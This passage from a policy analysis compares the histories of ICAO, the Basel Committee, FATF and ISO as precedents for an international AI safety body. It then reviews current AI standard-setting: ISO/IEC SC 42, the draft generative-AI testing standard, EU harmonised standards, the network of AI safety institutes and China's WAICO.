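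That division of labour would suit a small AI body, which could test and publish while governments imposed the penalties, but it would make the body depend on those governments. ICAO belongs in the "sponsor with incentives" cell because the American and European markets are so large that few countries can accept having their airlines shut out of them. Its founders' interest has also never really faded, because their own airlines and passengers use the system every day.

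Penalties of this kind would protect people less well from dangerous AI. An unsafe aircraft mainly endangers the people on board and beneath it, so a country can remove most of the risk to itself by refusing it permission to land. But criminals could use a frontier model to attack hospitals in a country where its developer had never sold anything. Closing the market to that developer would reduce its income and give it a reason to improve, but would leave the hospitals exposed in the meantime.

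### Bank capital and the pressure from New York and London

The central bank governors of the G10, a group of wealthy countries, set up the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision at the end of 1974 in response to the failure of Bankhaus Herstatt, a medium-sized West German bank. The West German authorities had closed the bank that June, in the middle of the American working day. Other banks had already paid it in German marks and never received the dollars they were due in New York. The committee's best-known recent rules, Basel III, followed the 2008 financial crisis.

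The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision has never needed to raise much money because its secretariat belongs to the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own and which earns its income by providing them with banking services. Members gained regular contact with the supervisors of foreign banks and agreed which country was responsible for supervising which branch. The committee was easy to found because it required very little of its members and had no legal power over them.

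A harder problem came up in the 1980s, over how much capital banks should hold. Capital is the money that shareholders have put in or left in a bank, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders suffer. A bank with more capital is safer but usually earns less for each pound its shareholders invest. If one country made its banks hold more capital, they would lose business to foreign rivals, while the greater stability would benefit everyone. Frontier developers face the same problem with expensive safety tests, so this is the closest parallel to AI in the histories of the four bodies.

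After Latin American governments struggled to repay their debts in 1982, the US Congress wanted American banks to hold more capital. The committee discussed a common standard for several years without agreeing on one. In January 1987, the United States and Britain announced a standard they had agreed on between themselves. Any large international bank needed to operate in New York and London, so the committee's other members could expect their banks to have to meet rules those members had not helped write. Japan, whose banks were growing fast on relatively little capital, soon joined the negotiations. The whole committee published an agreement, now known as Basel I, in July 1988.

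Basel I required international banks to hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of their assets, weighted by risk. A $100 loan to a company counted in full, so the bank needed $8 of capital. A home mortgage of the same size counted at half and needed $4. A loan to the government of a wealthy country counted as zero and needed no capital.

Scholars disagree about why the other countries accepted the agreement. Ethan Kapstein gave weight to both the market power of the United States and Britain and a concern about weak banks shared by central bankers everywhere. Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors saw the agreement mainly as a transfer of wealth. In their account, American politicians wanted stricter rules to satisfy voters but did not want American banks to lose business, so they used the country's market power to impose similar costs on foreign banks, especially Japanese ones.

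Beth Simmons argued that the dominant financial centre sets the rule and other countries react according to their own incentives. A bank with too little capital looks risky to its lenders, so foreign regulators had some reason to copy the American capital rule without being forced to. But a country can profit by attracting dirty money, so in cases like money laundering Simmons expected the leading countries to have to apply pressure.

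The history partly supports both sides. Japan joined the negotiations only after the Anglo-American announcement, which supports the arguments based on power. But it also won a concession that let banks count 45 per cent of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings as capital, and Japanese banks had large gains of that kind. More than 100 countries eventually adopted Basel I, including many with no important banks in New York or London. That fits Simmons's account better, although the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank also encouraged adoption.

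The Basel Committee kept going even when the United States, its leading member, lost some enthusiasm. American regulators required only the largest banks to follow the committee's second set of rules, Basel II, while the European Union wrote those rules into law for all its banks. The 2008 crisis then gave the committee a new purpose, and Basel III made large banks hold more assets they could sell quickly for cash. The new rules also made it harder for exporters in developing countries to finance trade, and most of those countries had no seat on the committee.

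The Basel case suggests that a safety standard can spread widely even if it is costly to follow. But two states with unusual market power had to break the committee's deadlock, 12 years after its founding. An AI body without such members might hold useful meetings for just as long and never agree on a standard comparable to the 8 per cent capital rule.

### The money-laundering lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) writes rules against money laundering. The G7, a group of large wealthy economies, founded it in Paris in 1989 out of concern that drug money threatened the banking system. Its 16 original members were high-income countries and included most of the world's major financial centres, according to GCSP's *The Fight Against Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing*. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the members extended its work to cover the financing of terrorism. It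 had 39 members by 2019, and most other countries belong to regional bodies that apply the same rules.

Member governments pay for the task force's small secretariat at the offices of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development in Paris. They did not expect the task force to be permanent, and for 30 years it worked under temporary mandates that ministers had to renew. Ministers kept renewing the mandate, perhaps because new concerns such as terrorism gave them reasons to. The task force received an open-ended mandate in 2019.

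FATF enforces its rules through peer review. Experts from other countries examine a country's laws and, since 2013, also rate how well those laws work in practice. If they find serious weaknesses and the country is slow to fix them, FATF may put it on a public list. The "grey list" is for countries that have agreed to an improvement plan. The "blacklist" is for the worst cases, and FATF can ask its members to take measures against the countries on it.

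FATF has used its lists against large countries as well as small ones. Its first blacklist, in June 2000, named 15 countries and territories, including Russia. Russia changed its laws, left the list in 2002 and became a member in 2003. FATF suspended it in 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine, which had little to do with money laundering. An AI body that admitted geopolitical rivals could face similar pressure to expel one of them.

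Most observers think the lists explain FATF's influence, but they disagree about how. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that the pressure comes largely from markets. Banks and investors treat a listing as a warning that a country is risky and may restrict its access to capital, which gives its government a reason to change its laws. In her account, this works only if investors trust FATF's assessments and the country has to compete for their money.

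This form of enforcement may cost FATF little, because it publishes a list and private banks act on it at their own expense. Banks act partly out of caution, but also because regulators in many countries require them to make extra checks on customers from listed countries. Much of the market's response therefore depends on state power.

*FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2021) reports results that, like some earlier findings, cast doubt on the market explanation. It offers only preliminary alternatives, and it is a conference paper described as work in progress, so it does not settle the matter. Governments may change their laws because they fear that banks will leave, and if they act quickly enough, the banks may never do so. Figures on the movement of money would then show little sign of the threat, even though it worked.

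The dispute matters for an AI body with little to offer. If Morse is right, the lists work because they cost countries money, and an AI body would need banks, insurers or customers to react in the same way. If Case-Ruchala and Nance are right, governments may be responding to something else, perhaps embarrassment in front of their peers or fear of the G7. An AI body could embarrass governments without a large budget, but it would need powerful members to inspire that kind of fear.

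A bigger doubt is whether the laws reduce money laundering. A government can pass the required law in time for the next review and then rarely prosecute anyone. *Anti-Money Laundering* (2019) describes the international system as apparently well established but with many deficiencies. GCSP gives estimates of $1.6 trillion to $4 trillion laundered each year. With a range that wide, it would be hard to tell whether 30 years of rules had cut the total by a third or had no effect.

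FATF's stricter treatment of weak countries after 2008, like the new banking rules, reduced the supply of trade finance to developing countries, because banks decided some customers were no longer worth serving. An AI blacklist could similarly hurt harmless software companies in a listed country without stopping a determined developer there.

### The bodies compared

| | **Who started it** | **Who pays** | **What members gain** | **What kept it going** |
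|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ISA** | National standards associations | Members, very little | Shared information and some common sizes | Mainly one engineer, until the war |
| **ISO** | Standards bodies of the wartime Allies | Members and buyers of standards | Compatible products; later, legal weight in trade | Growing trade and work done by national bodies |
| **ICAO** | Governments, at American invitation | Governments, with the United States paying most | Other countries accept their aircraft and pilots | Daily need, and penalties in large markets |
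| **Basel Committee** | G10 central banks | The central banks' own bank | Stability and similar rules for foreign rivals | New crises, and rules written into national law |
| **FATF** | The G7 | Member governments | Protection of their banks and a say in the rules | New threats, and fear of being listed |

The ISA came closest to operating without a dominant sponsor or a material incentive, and it failed. Of the bodies that survived, ISO in its first 20 years comes closest. No country was its dominant sponsor, its recommendations had little legal force, and members paid dues for years before it published much. But the firms behind those members could expect to save money once their parts fitted together, and most AI safety standards lack that benefit.

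ICAO, the Basel Committee and FATF are more like an AI safety body in what they ask of members, because their rules cost money to follow and protect other people. All three also had powerful states behind them and could make noncompliance expensive. None of the five bodies combines ISO's lack of a sponsor with rules as costly as Basel's, so people who design AI bodies on these models have to work out for themselves how a body without a sponsor could get members to follow costly rules. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites ICAO and FATF as precedents for a body to set AI safety standards, but leaves open how to give states a reason to take part.

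Choosing famous organisations also makes success look easier than it is. Successful bodies have archives, anniversary books and former officials willing to give interviews. The ISA has a recorded history largely because ISO took over its committees, and a body that failed without a successor may have left only a few letters. Even Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's count of organisations that ended excludes every attempt that never had a budget.

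Copying whatever the surviving standards bodies have in common is risky. Their histories are only weak evidence that a crisis is the best time to found an AI safety body. The Basel Committee began after a bank failure, and ISO and ICAO grew out of a world war. But the ISA also followed a world war and did not survive, and nobody has counted the bodies that governments promised after a disaster and then forgot.

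## Studies of how AI standards are set today

In April 2026, more than 250 AI experts from over 35 national standards bodies met in Singapore for five days. It was the 17th plenary meeting of SC 42, the AI subcommittee of ISO and the IEC, and the United States and China both took part, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). The American standards body runs SC 42's secretariat, but the work doesn't depend on any single state or firm, because national bodies send their own experts and ISO is funded mainly by dues and sales. Rival states are therefore already writing AI standards together without a dominant sponsor. Several researchers have studied which standards this produces and who uses them.

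### Why experts from rival countries cooperate

Cooperation on AI standards depends heavily on the setting, according to *Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting* (von Ingersleben‐Seip, 2023). Technical experts from the United States and China readily work together on technical standards in transnational standards organisations, but governments are much less willing to work together on global ethical standards in international organisations.

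She explains the difference by three variables, which are the actors (who belongs to the organisation), the issues it works on, and the "games" members play (the strategic situation they face when they try to agree). In the 20-state example, states could gain by free-riding when they were choosing safety tests, but not when they were choosing a common format.

Her explanation also draws on the idea of public goods. Any country can use a published ethical standard, so a government might leave producing one to others.

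Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) object to this last step in a footnote to *Both Eyes Open*. They argue that her data are better explained by countries wanting different ethical standards than by countries free-riding on each other's work to produce them. A government that wanted to free-ride would stay out of the drafting and use whatever the others wrote, rather than turn up and fight for its own wording.

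The two explanations call for different remedies. If governments were leaving the drafting to others, a modest shared budget could pay for that work. Money would do little to resolve a clash of values, so a standards body would have to choose subjects on which governments differ less, or let each country set its own targets.

Both explanations concern how standards are written, but an AI safety body's harder problem is compliance. Values may divide governments less over safety than over privacy or free speech, since few governments would defend a model that helps criminals shut down hospitals. Yet even a government that fully agrees with a safety standard can gain by letting its developers skip the tests. Bova and colleagues expect large economies not to enforce commitments that would put them behind their rivals.

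It is also hard to tell which of the three variables matters, because they tend to change together. Experts usually meet in standards bodies to discuss technical questions, and governments usually meet elsewhere to discuss political ones. A better test is a case in which experts in a standards body take on an ethical question. Such cases exist, because ISO, the IEC and IEEE all work on AI ethics, according to AI Standards Hub, a British database of AI standards.

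For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (2025), Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people about standards for fairness in large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. The interviewees came from the established standards bodies, from rival groups such as industry consortia, and from the governments and companies that use standards. Roberts and Ziosi chose this mix because people who write standards have an interest in there being more of them.

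Many interviewees doubted that standards bodies could settle questions of value, because their procedures require members to put disagreements in technical terms. One cited the American "four-fifths rule". If an employer's software selects 50 per cent of male applicants, the rule treats a rate below 40 per cent for women as a possible sign of discrimination. The interviewee said that a system built to a standard containing this rule would be illegal to use in Britain, where equality law differs.

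The experts did publish an ISO/IEC report on bias, but it treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and does not deal directly with fairness. The question of fairness seems to divide even experts, who reached agreement partly by leaving it out. Members of an AI safety body might similarly agree on how to test whether a model can break into a power network but disagree about how much risk justifies holding the model back.

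### What standards do to investment

If technical standards help the firms that follow them and ethical standards cost those firms money, the two should affect firms' spending differently. In *Crafting an AI Compass*, a working paper in financial economics, Canayaz and Wang (2024) looked for this difference in company accounts from 2017 to 2022.

Successful firms may both invest more and push for more standards, so a correlation between standards and spending would not show that one causes the other. Canayaz and Wang needed something that changed the number of standards but did not otherwise affect firms, and they used the rotating seats on the United Nations Security Council. Ten of the council's 15 seats rotate among countries for two-year terms. Earlier research had found that American aid to a country rises by 59 per cent while it holds one of these seats, perhaps in return for its votes.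 Canayaz and Wang reasoned that such favours could also change how friendly a country is to American proposals in standards committees.

They therefore measured what share of the countries in American-run committees held a rotating seat. In 2021, five of the 44 countries did. They used changes in this share to predict how many standards those committees published the next year, and used the predicted number to explain investment by American firms. They did the same for Britain and France, the other permanent members of the Council that run relevant committees.

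The table gives some of their results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely a figure normally varies.

| **When this rises by one standard deviation** | **This changes** | **By (standard deviations)** |
|---|---|---|
| All AI standards from American-run committees | Research spending by American firms, relative to firms in other countries that run committees | +0.24 |
| Machine-learning standards | Capital spending | +0.22 |
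| Data-interchange standards | Research spending | +0.12 |
| Privacy standards | Research spending | −0.61 |

Canayaz and Wang explain the first three results by uncertainty. A firm that does not know which of two technologies will win puts off investing in either. A standard that endorses one of them removes that uncertainty, so the firm can invest. Privacy and ethical standards work differently in their account, because they restrict what a firm may do with its data whichever technology it picks.

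This fits the theory well, but the figures are hard to rely on for several reasons. Canayaz and Wang use a very broad category of "AI standards", counting 5,456 published since 1972 by committees that the American government considers important for AI. More than half came from two committees, one for industrial data and another best known for the JPEG and MPEG formats for pictures and video. SC 42 did not exist until 2017.

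The timing is also a problem, because ISO standards usually take 18 to 36 months to write. Experts had therefore drafted much of what a committee published in a given year before the previous year's change in Security Council seats, though friendlier members could still have helped a finished draft through its last vote. The method also assumes that Security Council seats affect firms only through standards, and nobody can test that directly. Canayaz and Wang checked it indirectly using six countries that run committees but have no permanent seat, including Germany and Japan. They found no significant effect, as they should have if the method works.

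The main estimates also depend on only three countries over six years, so the share of friendly members takes at most 18 different values. With so few values, a privacy law or a tax change in one country could coincide with a change in seats and distort the result. Privacy standards are voluntary, so their very large estimated effect gives some reason to suspect that this happened.

The direction of the results is more believable than their size. If the direction is right, it is in firms' own interest to pay for technical standards and to avoid standards that protect other people. Lower research spending is not necessarily bad for society, because company accounts leave out any public benefit from better privacy. But it is a cost to the firm, and safety tests would probably be one too.

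### Hundreds of standards and few known users

Researchers disagree on how many AI standards exist. Schiff (2026), in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, analysed 517 entries in the AI Standards Hub's database, less than a tenth of Canayaz and Wang's total. ISO and the IEC jointly, IEEE and the ITU were among the most active publishers, each with more than 50 entries. The database contains fewer separate standards than entries, because it lists drafts and counts some updated versions as new entries; one IEEE standard appears three times.

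The standards cover very different subjects. According to ITU, ISO/IEC 42005 sets out how to assess an AI system's impact, and ISO/IEC 42006 specifies what auditors of AI management systems must be able to do. Others cover speech recognition, self-driving vehicles or terminology. Schiff separates standards that prescribe a procedure from those that require a result. ISO/IEC's reports on bias and on robustness, meaning how well a system copes with unexpected inputs, tend to be of the second kind. But Schiff notes that such documents often do not set a precise threshold. A developer could follow them carefully and still not know whether its model was safe enough to release.

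A large number of standards is not a problem in itself. Schiff cites research that found more than 250 in the design of a single laptop, but those mostly complement one another, since a laptop needs both a working screen and a working USB port. AI standards often overlap, so a firm may be able to choose the one with the weakest requirements. The database does not show how often firms do this, because it lists documents and not the firms that use them.

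Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees reported that firms had begun to adopt a few international AI standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for management systems, but that most such standards had few users. They also described a general sense of being overwhelmed by the choice of standards and of documents from industry groups and government institutes that work much like standards. These are impressions rather than counts, because no public dataset records which firms follow which standards. Kerry describes adoption as the main test of a standard's quality, so this gap is serious.

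Certification has done less to spread AI standards than it did to spread environmental management standards. ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, spread partly because customers expected it of their suppliers, but developers of frontier models sell to hospitals, banks, schools and millions of individuals, so few customers are big enough to insist on certification. Interviewees also pointed out that developers keep changing their models, so a certificate may describe a version nobody uses any more. Some thought certifying the developer would make more sense than certifying the model.

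### Paying inspectors who find nothing

Certification also needs inspectors who look hard for problems. Bova and colleagues built a mathematical model of how to pay such inspectors. In the model, governments set safety targets, and private inspectors check whether AI developers meet them. Each inspector chooses whether to do thorough or cursory work, and developers can see its choice.

In the main example, a thorough inspection costs the inspector 1 unit more than a cursory one. Thorough inspections catch 60 per cent of unsafe developers, while cursory ones catch none. The government has 1.2 units to spend on each inspection.

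Paying the 1.2 as a bounty for each unsafe developer caught fails where the risk of being caught deters developers. They behave safely whenever they see a thorough inspector, so that inspector catches nobody and loses 1, while a cursory inspector breaks even. Inspectors learn to stop inspecting thoroughly, and developers return to unsafe practices.

Bova and colleagues recommend paying every inspector 1.2 and taking the payment back from any that missed an unsafe developer. A thorough inspector whose developers behave safely earns 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. A cursory inspector faces unsafe developers, misses them and loses the payment, so it earns nothing. Because thorough work pays slightly better, most inspectors in the model choose it, although some occasionally drift back to cursory work.

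This result comes from a model, not from a study of real inspectors, but it suggests an expense that a safety body would find hard to justify to its members. They would have to keep paying for inspections that found nothing, because the inspections would be preventing the problems they were meant to find. The scheme also requires a government that can force developers to accept inspection and can learn by other means when an inspector has missed something. A body without a dominant sponsor would have to rely on its members for both powers.

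### Who does the drafting

ISO and the IEC give each country one vote, but influence depends on who has time to write the standards. Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that civil society groups, small firms and poorer countries took too little part in the work. One estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another said that well-paid company representatives may spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Delegations from poorer countries were smaller and often abstained.

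Some interviewees said that large technology companies place experts on several national committees. A company with offices in six countries could influence six votes. An AI safety body that copied the one-country, one-vote rule would be open to the same tactic.

Yet some of the companies that matter most for frontier safety hardly took part. Interviewees described OpenAI as largely absent. Roberts and Ziosi link this to the kind of standard involved. Internet companies' products need common protocols to work, but a chatbot works without an ISO standard on bias. Newer AI developers have therefore put more effort into industry groups, and in September 2026, according to the news outlet CNA, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were considering their own self-regulatory body.

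China has put much effort into the older bodies. In November 2026, its market regulator said that China was leading work on 29 basic international AI standards and had nearly 400 experts registered with ISO bodies, according to 界面新闻's *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案* (2026), a Chinese news report. The next day, the headline of 南方都市报's *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准，涉及数据治理、人机交互等关键领域* (2026) gave the number of AI standards under Chinese leadership as 78, in fields including data governance and human-machine interaction.

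These figures are a government's account of its own success, and a country can start a standard that others never use. They do support von Ingersleben‐Seip's observation that rivalry has not driven China out of shared technical work. China had no secretariats in the committees Canayaz and Wang studied, so it was leading projects inside committees that other countries ran. It may be doing so to cooperate, to favour Chinese firms, or both. The motive hardly matters for founding a body, because either one brings experts to the meeting. It matters more later, if members come to suspect that a safety test favours one country's models.

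### The draft on testing generative AI

ISO/IEC 42119-8, the standard that got the most attention at the Singapore meeting, is closer to AI safety than most of SC 42's work. It would set common methods for testing generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. It covers benchmarking (giving different systems the same tasks and comparing their scores) and red teaming (trying to make a system misbehave). Singapore proposed it and calls it the first international standard of its kind, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), a press release from one of the two government agencies behind it.

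*Singapore proposes world's first international standard for GenAI testing* (Ler, 2026) reports that, according to the agencies, the standard would make test results easier to reproduce and compare. In that respect it resembles a compatibility standard. A test report is more useful to a developer if regulators and customers in 20 countries understand it than if only one country does, so members have a selfish reason to agree on the method. The agencies do not say that the standard would set a pass mark, and the costs and disagreements would begin if it did.

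Singapore has done some of a sponsor's work for this one standard, though it is not a dominant sponsor. It hosted the plenary and ran workshops for its neighbours, and the draft builds on testing tools it had already developed at home. It has since started a programme to accredit outside firms that test AI, according to Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce*. Singapore also stands to gain from the standard, because those firms would find more customers if other countries accepted the same methods.

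ISO's procedure makes it fairly easy to start a project like this. Two-thirds of the committee's members must approve the proposal, and at least five countries must promise to take an active part. The second requirement works like a small minimum-participation clause for a single document. The other members can leave the drafting to those countries and still use the standard, but this free-riding does little harm because a standard needs only one competent group of authors.

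Finishing a standard takes longer, because the experts must write a working draft and send it to the whole committee for comments. The national bodies then vote on a revised text, which needs two-thirds in favour and no more than a quarter against, and the final draft must pass a vote with the same thresholds. ISO/IEC 42119-8 was still a proposed standard at the April meeting. If it takes the usual 18 to 36 months from then, ISO and the IEC will publish it between October 2027 and April 2029. They could publish it sooner if much of the drafting was already complete.

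Three years is a long time in AI. A standard that ISO published in early 2026 after three years of work would have been started a few months after ChatGPT appeared. ISO has faster routes, including one that lets an outside organisation submit a text it has already written, but Roberts and Ziosi warn that less scrutiny on these routes makes it easier for companies to get their way. Wider participation also has a drawback, because newcomers sometimes reopened questions that the regular members had nearly settled.

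### Leaving the frontier to others

Roberts and Ziosi conclude that ISO and similar bodies should concentrate on "trailing-edge" problems, which experts already understand fairly well, rather than write detailed standards for the newest systems. These bodies would set general rules, such as how a developer should organise its testing, while newer and faster organisations would write the technical details for "leading-edge" problems. For example, a standard might require developers to test for dangerous abilities and leave the choice of tests to a partner that updates them every few months.

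Roberts and Ziosi considered letting newer organisations replace ISO altogether. That is roughly what happened with the internet, where the Internet Engineering Task Force, an open group of engineers, set the standards that people used. But those were compatibility standards, which companies had their own reasons to write well. For standards that protect outsiders, Roberts and Ziosi think the older bodies' links to governments and certifiers can supply some of the missing pressure to write them well.

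The division of labour is sensible, and parts of it already exist. MLCommons, an engineering consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, has a formal link with the ISO and IEC committees. Roberts and Ziosi thought links were weak with the AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that test advanced models. Their evidence comes from a single case, which they do not claim represents AI standards in general. Fairness may be harder to standardise than security against hackers, on which ISO has decades of experience.

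Under this advice, a body without a sponsor would also leave the most expensive work to its partners. Running up-to-date tests on frontier models takes scarce engineers and a lot of computing power, and the partners that can do it depend on money from governments or from the companies they test. The body could probably sustain the trailing-edge part with ISO's usual mixture of dues, sales and borrowed experts, but the leading-edge part would still need a funder.

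Those partners would also have to decide which countries to include. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes three possible memberships. The smallest is the group of mostly wealthy democracies that signed a declaration on AI safety in Seoul in 2024. Another would aim for agreement between the United States and China, possibly with the Seoul group as well. The broadest would copy the membership of SC 42, which includes Brazil, Egypt and India. The paper suggests that all three could operate at once. A small group should be able to update its tests faster, though countries outside it would have less reason to trust the results.

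### How European law rewards firms that follow standards

The European Union gives firms a strong reason to follow AI standards without making the standards compulsory. Its AI Act sets broad legal requirements for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to turn those requirements into detailed technical rules. A finished text becomes a "harmonised standard" once the Commission accepts it and lists it in the EU's official journal.

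A firm that follows a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities assume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A firm may comply in its own way instead, but it then has to demonstrate that its way is good enough. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, a developer can assess its own product only if it has applied the harmonised standards. Otherwise, it must pay an outside body to do the assessment.

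This puts the European standards in the "sponsor with incentives" cell. Firms follow them to reduce their legal risk when selling in a market of about 450 million people. The arrangement resembles the WTO's presumption in favour of international standards, except that it directly protects companies rather than governments.

The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by the end of April 2025, but CEN and CENELEC missed that date. In October 2025, hoping to finish by the end of 2026, they agreed on emergency measures, including skipping the final vote on drafts that had already won enough support. Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, so firms would have had to comply before the standards were available. The EU has since postponed those duties, the first of them to December 2027.

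So even a sponsor with a huge market and a legal deadline could not get experts to agree much faster than ISO does. This may be partly because the details are political. *European standardization in flux* (2026) describes the EU's dilemma: it has good reasons to hand detailed rules to private experts, but the rules are too contentious for it to give up control. Interfering more would give the EU that control but could damage the standards bodies' reputation for independence.

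The presumption of conformity under the EU's AI Act helps an international body only indirectly. CEN and CENELEC are adopting some ISO/IEC standards unchanged, but Roberts and Ziosi report that the EU's experts found others inadequate for the Act's purposes. A developer could therefore follow an international standard and still have to meet a different European one. The Commission's request for standards concerns high-risk uses, and the Act deals separately with the general-purpose models on which frontier safety depends. Passing a new body's tests for those models would give developers no presumption of conformity unless the EU decided to adopt the tests.

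## Attempts led by governments

Testing frontier models costs more than ISO and its partners can easily raise. Since 2020, governments have tried several times to organise this testing themselves, or to agree that someone should. China sponsored one attempt, and several others began with a few middle-sized countries and very little money.

### The Global Partnership on AI

In December 2018, Canada and France proposed an international panel of AI experts, loosely modelled on the one that assesses climate science. American officials objected that it could hold back innovation, and the United States agreed to join only in May 2020, partly to counter China's influence over AI. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) started the next month with 14 countries and the European Union as members.

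The founders of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence kept its costs low. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which also houses the Financial Action Task Force on money laundering, supplied the secretariat. Canada, Quebec and France paid for centres in Montreal and Paris that supported the partnership's experts. The experts wrote reports on subjects such as data governance and the future of work, and member governments had a say in what they studied.

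GPAI did not require its members to test or restrict any model. It therefore shows only that middle powers can start an AI body when members have to do almost nothing, and even then they waited for the United States before launching GPAI.

By 2024, GPAI's membership had roughly doubled. That July, the members agreed to combine it with the OECD's own work on AI. The combined partnership kept the GPAI name and had 44 members. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni would probably class this as a merger. The OECD already had a set of AI principles and a policy group that many of the same governments attended, so officials had been going to two sets of meetings on similar subjects. GPAI was easy to absorb because it used a borrowed secretariat, which had also made it easy to start.

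### The network of AI safety institutes

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, several governments agreed to link their AI safety institutes. Nine countries and the European Union sent representatives to the network's first meeting, in San Francisco that November. The United States hosted it and took the chair.

The network was very loosely organised. Just before the meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo pointed out in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that it was not a standard-setting body and had no formal procedures for admitting members or making decisions. They saw it more as a gathering of organisations than as an organisation itself. Each government paid for its own institute, and they suggested a joint fund and a small secretariat to give the network some continuity.

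Members stood to gain mainly from one another's knowledge. Only some institutes had access to companies' models, so sharing results would inform the others and save everyone from repeating the same tests. But companies that voluntarily let an institute test their models might stop if they knew that nine other members would see the results. Tests of how much a model helps with cyberattacks also involve national security, which governments are reluctant to discuss even with allies.

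Adan and colleagues therefore suggested that the institutes begin by sharing safe information, such as testing software, lists of what to test for and definitions of an AI incident. The institutes' first joint exercises fit this advice. In San Francisco, the American, British and Singaporean institutes reported on a joint trial of Meta's Llama 3.1. Because they all tested the same model, they could see how differences in their methods changed the results. They didn't need a company's permission because anyone could download the model.

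American priorities changed two months later, when Donald Trump returned to office. In June 2025, his administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The network continued its work, and in 2025 it reported an exercise led by Singapore on testing models in ten languages. It also reported an exercise on testing AI agents, in which Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and Britain led the work on cyberattacks. In December 2025, the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator.

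The network is one of the few groups to survive after the state leading it lost interest in AI safety. The United States remained a member, however, so the network never had to replace American experts. It also had no common budget, and therefore no American contributions to lose. Britain could take over the lead because its institute was at least as well developed as the American one.

The network's new name also shows that its members could still agree on measurement. Like Singapore's draft ISO standard, shared measurement is closer to a compatibility standard than to a safety standard. The network cannot make a developer act on the results of those measurements.

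### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's role in founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) resembles that of a sponsor, as theorists of hegemony use the term. Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization in Shanghai in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping repeated the proposal to Asia-Pacific leaders that October. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. No country had formally announced before then that it would join, according to *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

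aicentral, in *China Plants The Flag*, infers that Chinese diplomats had been negotiating with the other governments in private. A joint ceremony also removes the risk of being the only country to sign, and a sponsor can arrange one far more easily than 29 governments can among themselves.

The signatories included ten African and twelve Asian countries, as well as Russia, Brazil and Serbia, but no major Western democracy. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, including Vietnam, Iran, Georgia and Tanzania, according to Qianlong, a Beijing news site. By November, less than a year and a half after WAICO was first proposed, 38 countries had signed.

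#### What members gain

At the conference that followed the signing, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years, according to Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*. China also plans centres for applying AI with blocs such as the African Union, and aicentral adds that China will install its weather-prediction system in 30 countries.

These benefits are modest. If only the 37 other signatories used the training places, each would get about 27 a year. But China offered the places to developing countries in general. It also plans to run the centres through organisations such as BRICS, whose members include India, which did not sign in July. A government could apparently get much of this without joining WAICO, so the training and the centres are not really club goods.

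Other motives probably mattered more. When Kazakhstan's government published its draft decision for public comment, it said it wanted to gain access to an international forum for exchanging good practice, increase its AI capacity and narrow the technological gap, according to Mail.ru's news service. Joining as a founder may also please Beijing, which many of these countries depend on for trade and loans.

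WAICO also gives attention to subjects that other AI bodies neglect. aicentral cites an academic study that compared WAICO with 15 existing bodies and found that none of the eight Western or like-minded ones put economic development at the centre of its work. A health ministry with few computers and no AI developers to regulate could have more reason to attend a discussion of economic development than one about how to test frontier models.

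#### Whether it can set safety standards

WAICO's functions include harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by RCC, an association of communications authorities from former Soviet states. Kazakhstan's draft describes "common approaches" to AI governance, standardisation and safe development, for civilian purposes only.

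So WAICO may deal with safety standards, but neither description includes inspecting developers or penalising members. Harmonising standards can also mean aligning existing national rules without writing new ones. The limit to civilian uses would complicate safety work, because the same frontier model can help both a hospital's programmers and a military hacking unit.

In November 2026, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry said the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

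A demanding safety standard would also directly affect very few members. China is the only signatory with developers close to the frontier. One of them, Moonshot AI, launched its Kimi K3 model around the time of the signing and planned to let anyone download it. If WAICO required outside testing before such a release, Chinese companies would bear nearly all the burden, while the other members would mostly benefit. China might accept this, like the state in the example that valued its own compliance enough to act alone, but then it could pass a domestic law and would not need WAICO.

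The other members could still affect safety after a model's release, because they will often be the ones installing downloaded models in banks and government offices. A shared standard for that work could be useful and fairly cheap.

#### Ratification

Signing a treaty usually means a government intends to join, and ratification makes the commitment final. The Standing Committee of China's legislature approved the WAICO agreement on 6 November 2026, Beijing Daily reported, and the foreign ministry said China was the first country to ratify. Russia's government has also accepted the agreement and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to the Russian news agency Tatar-inform.

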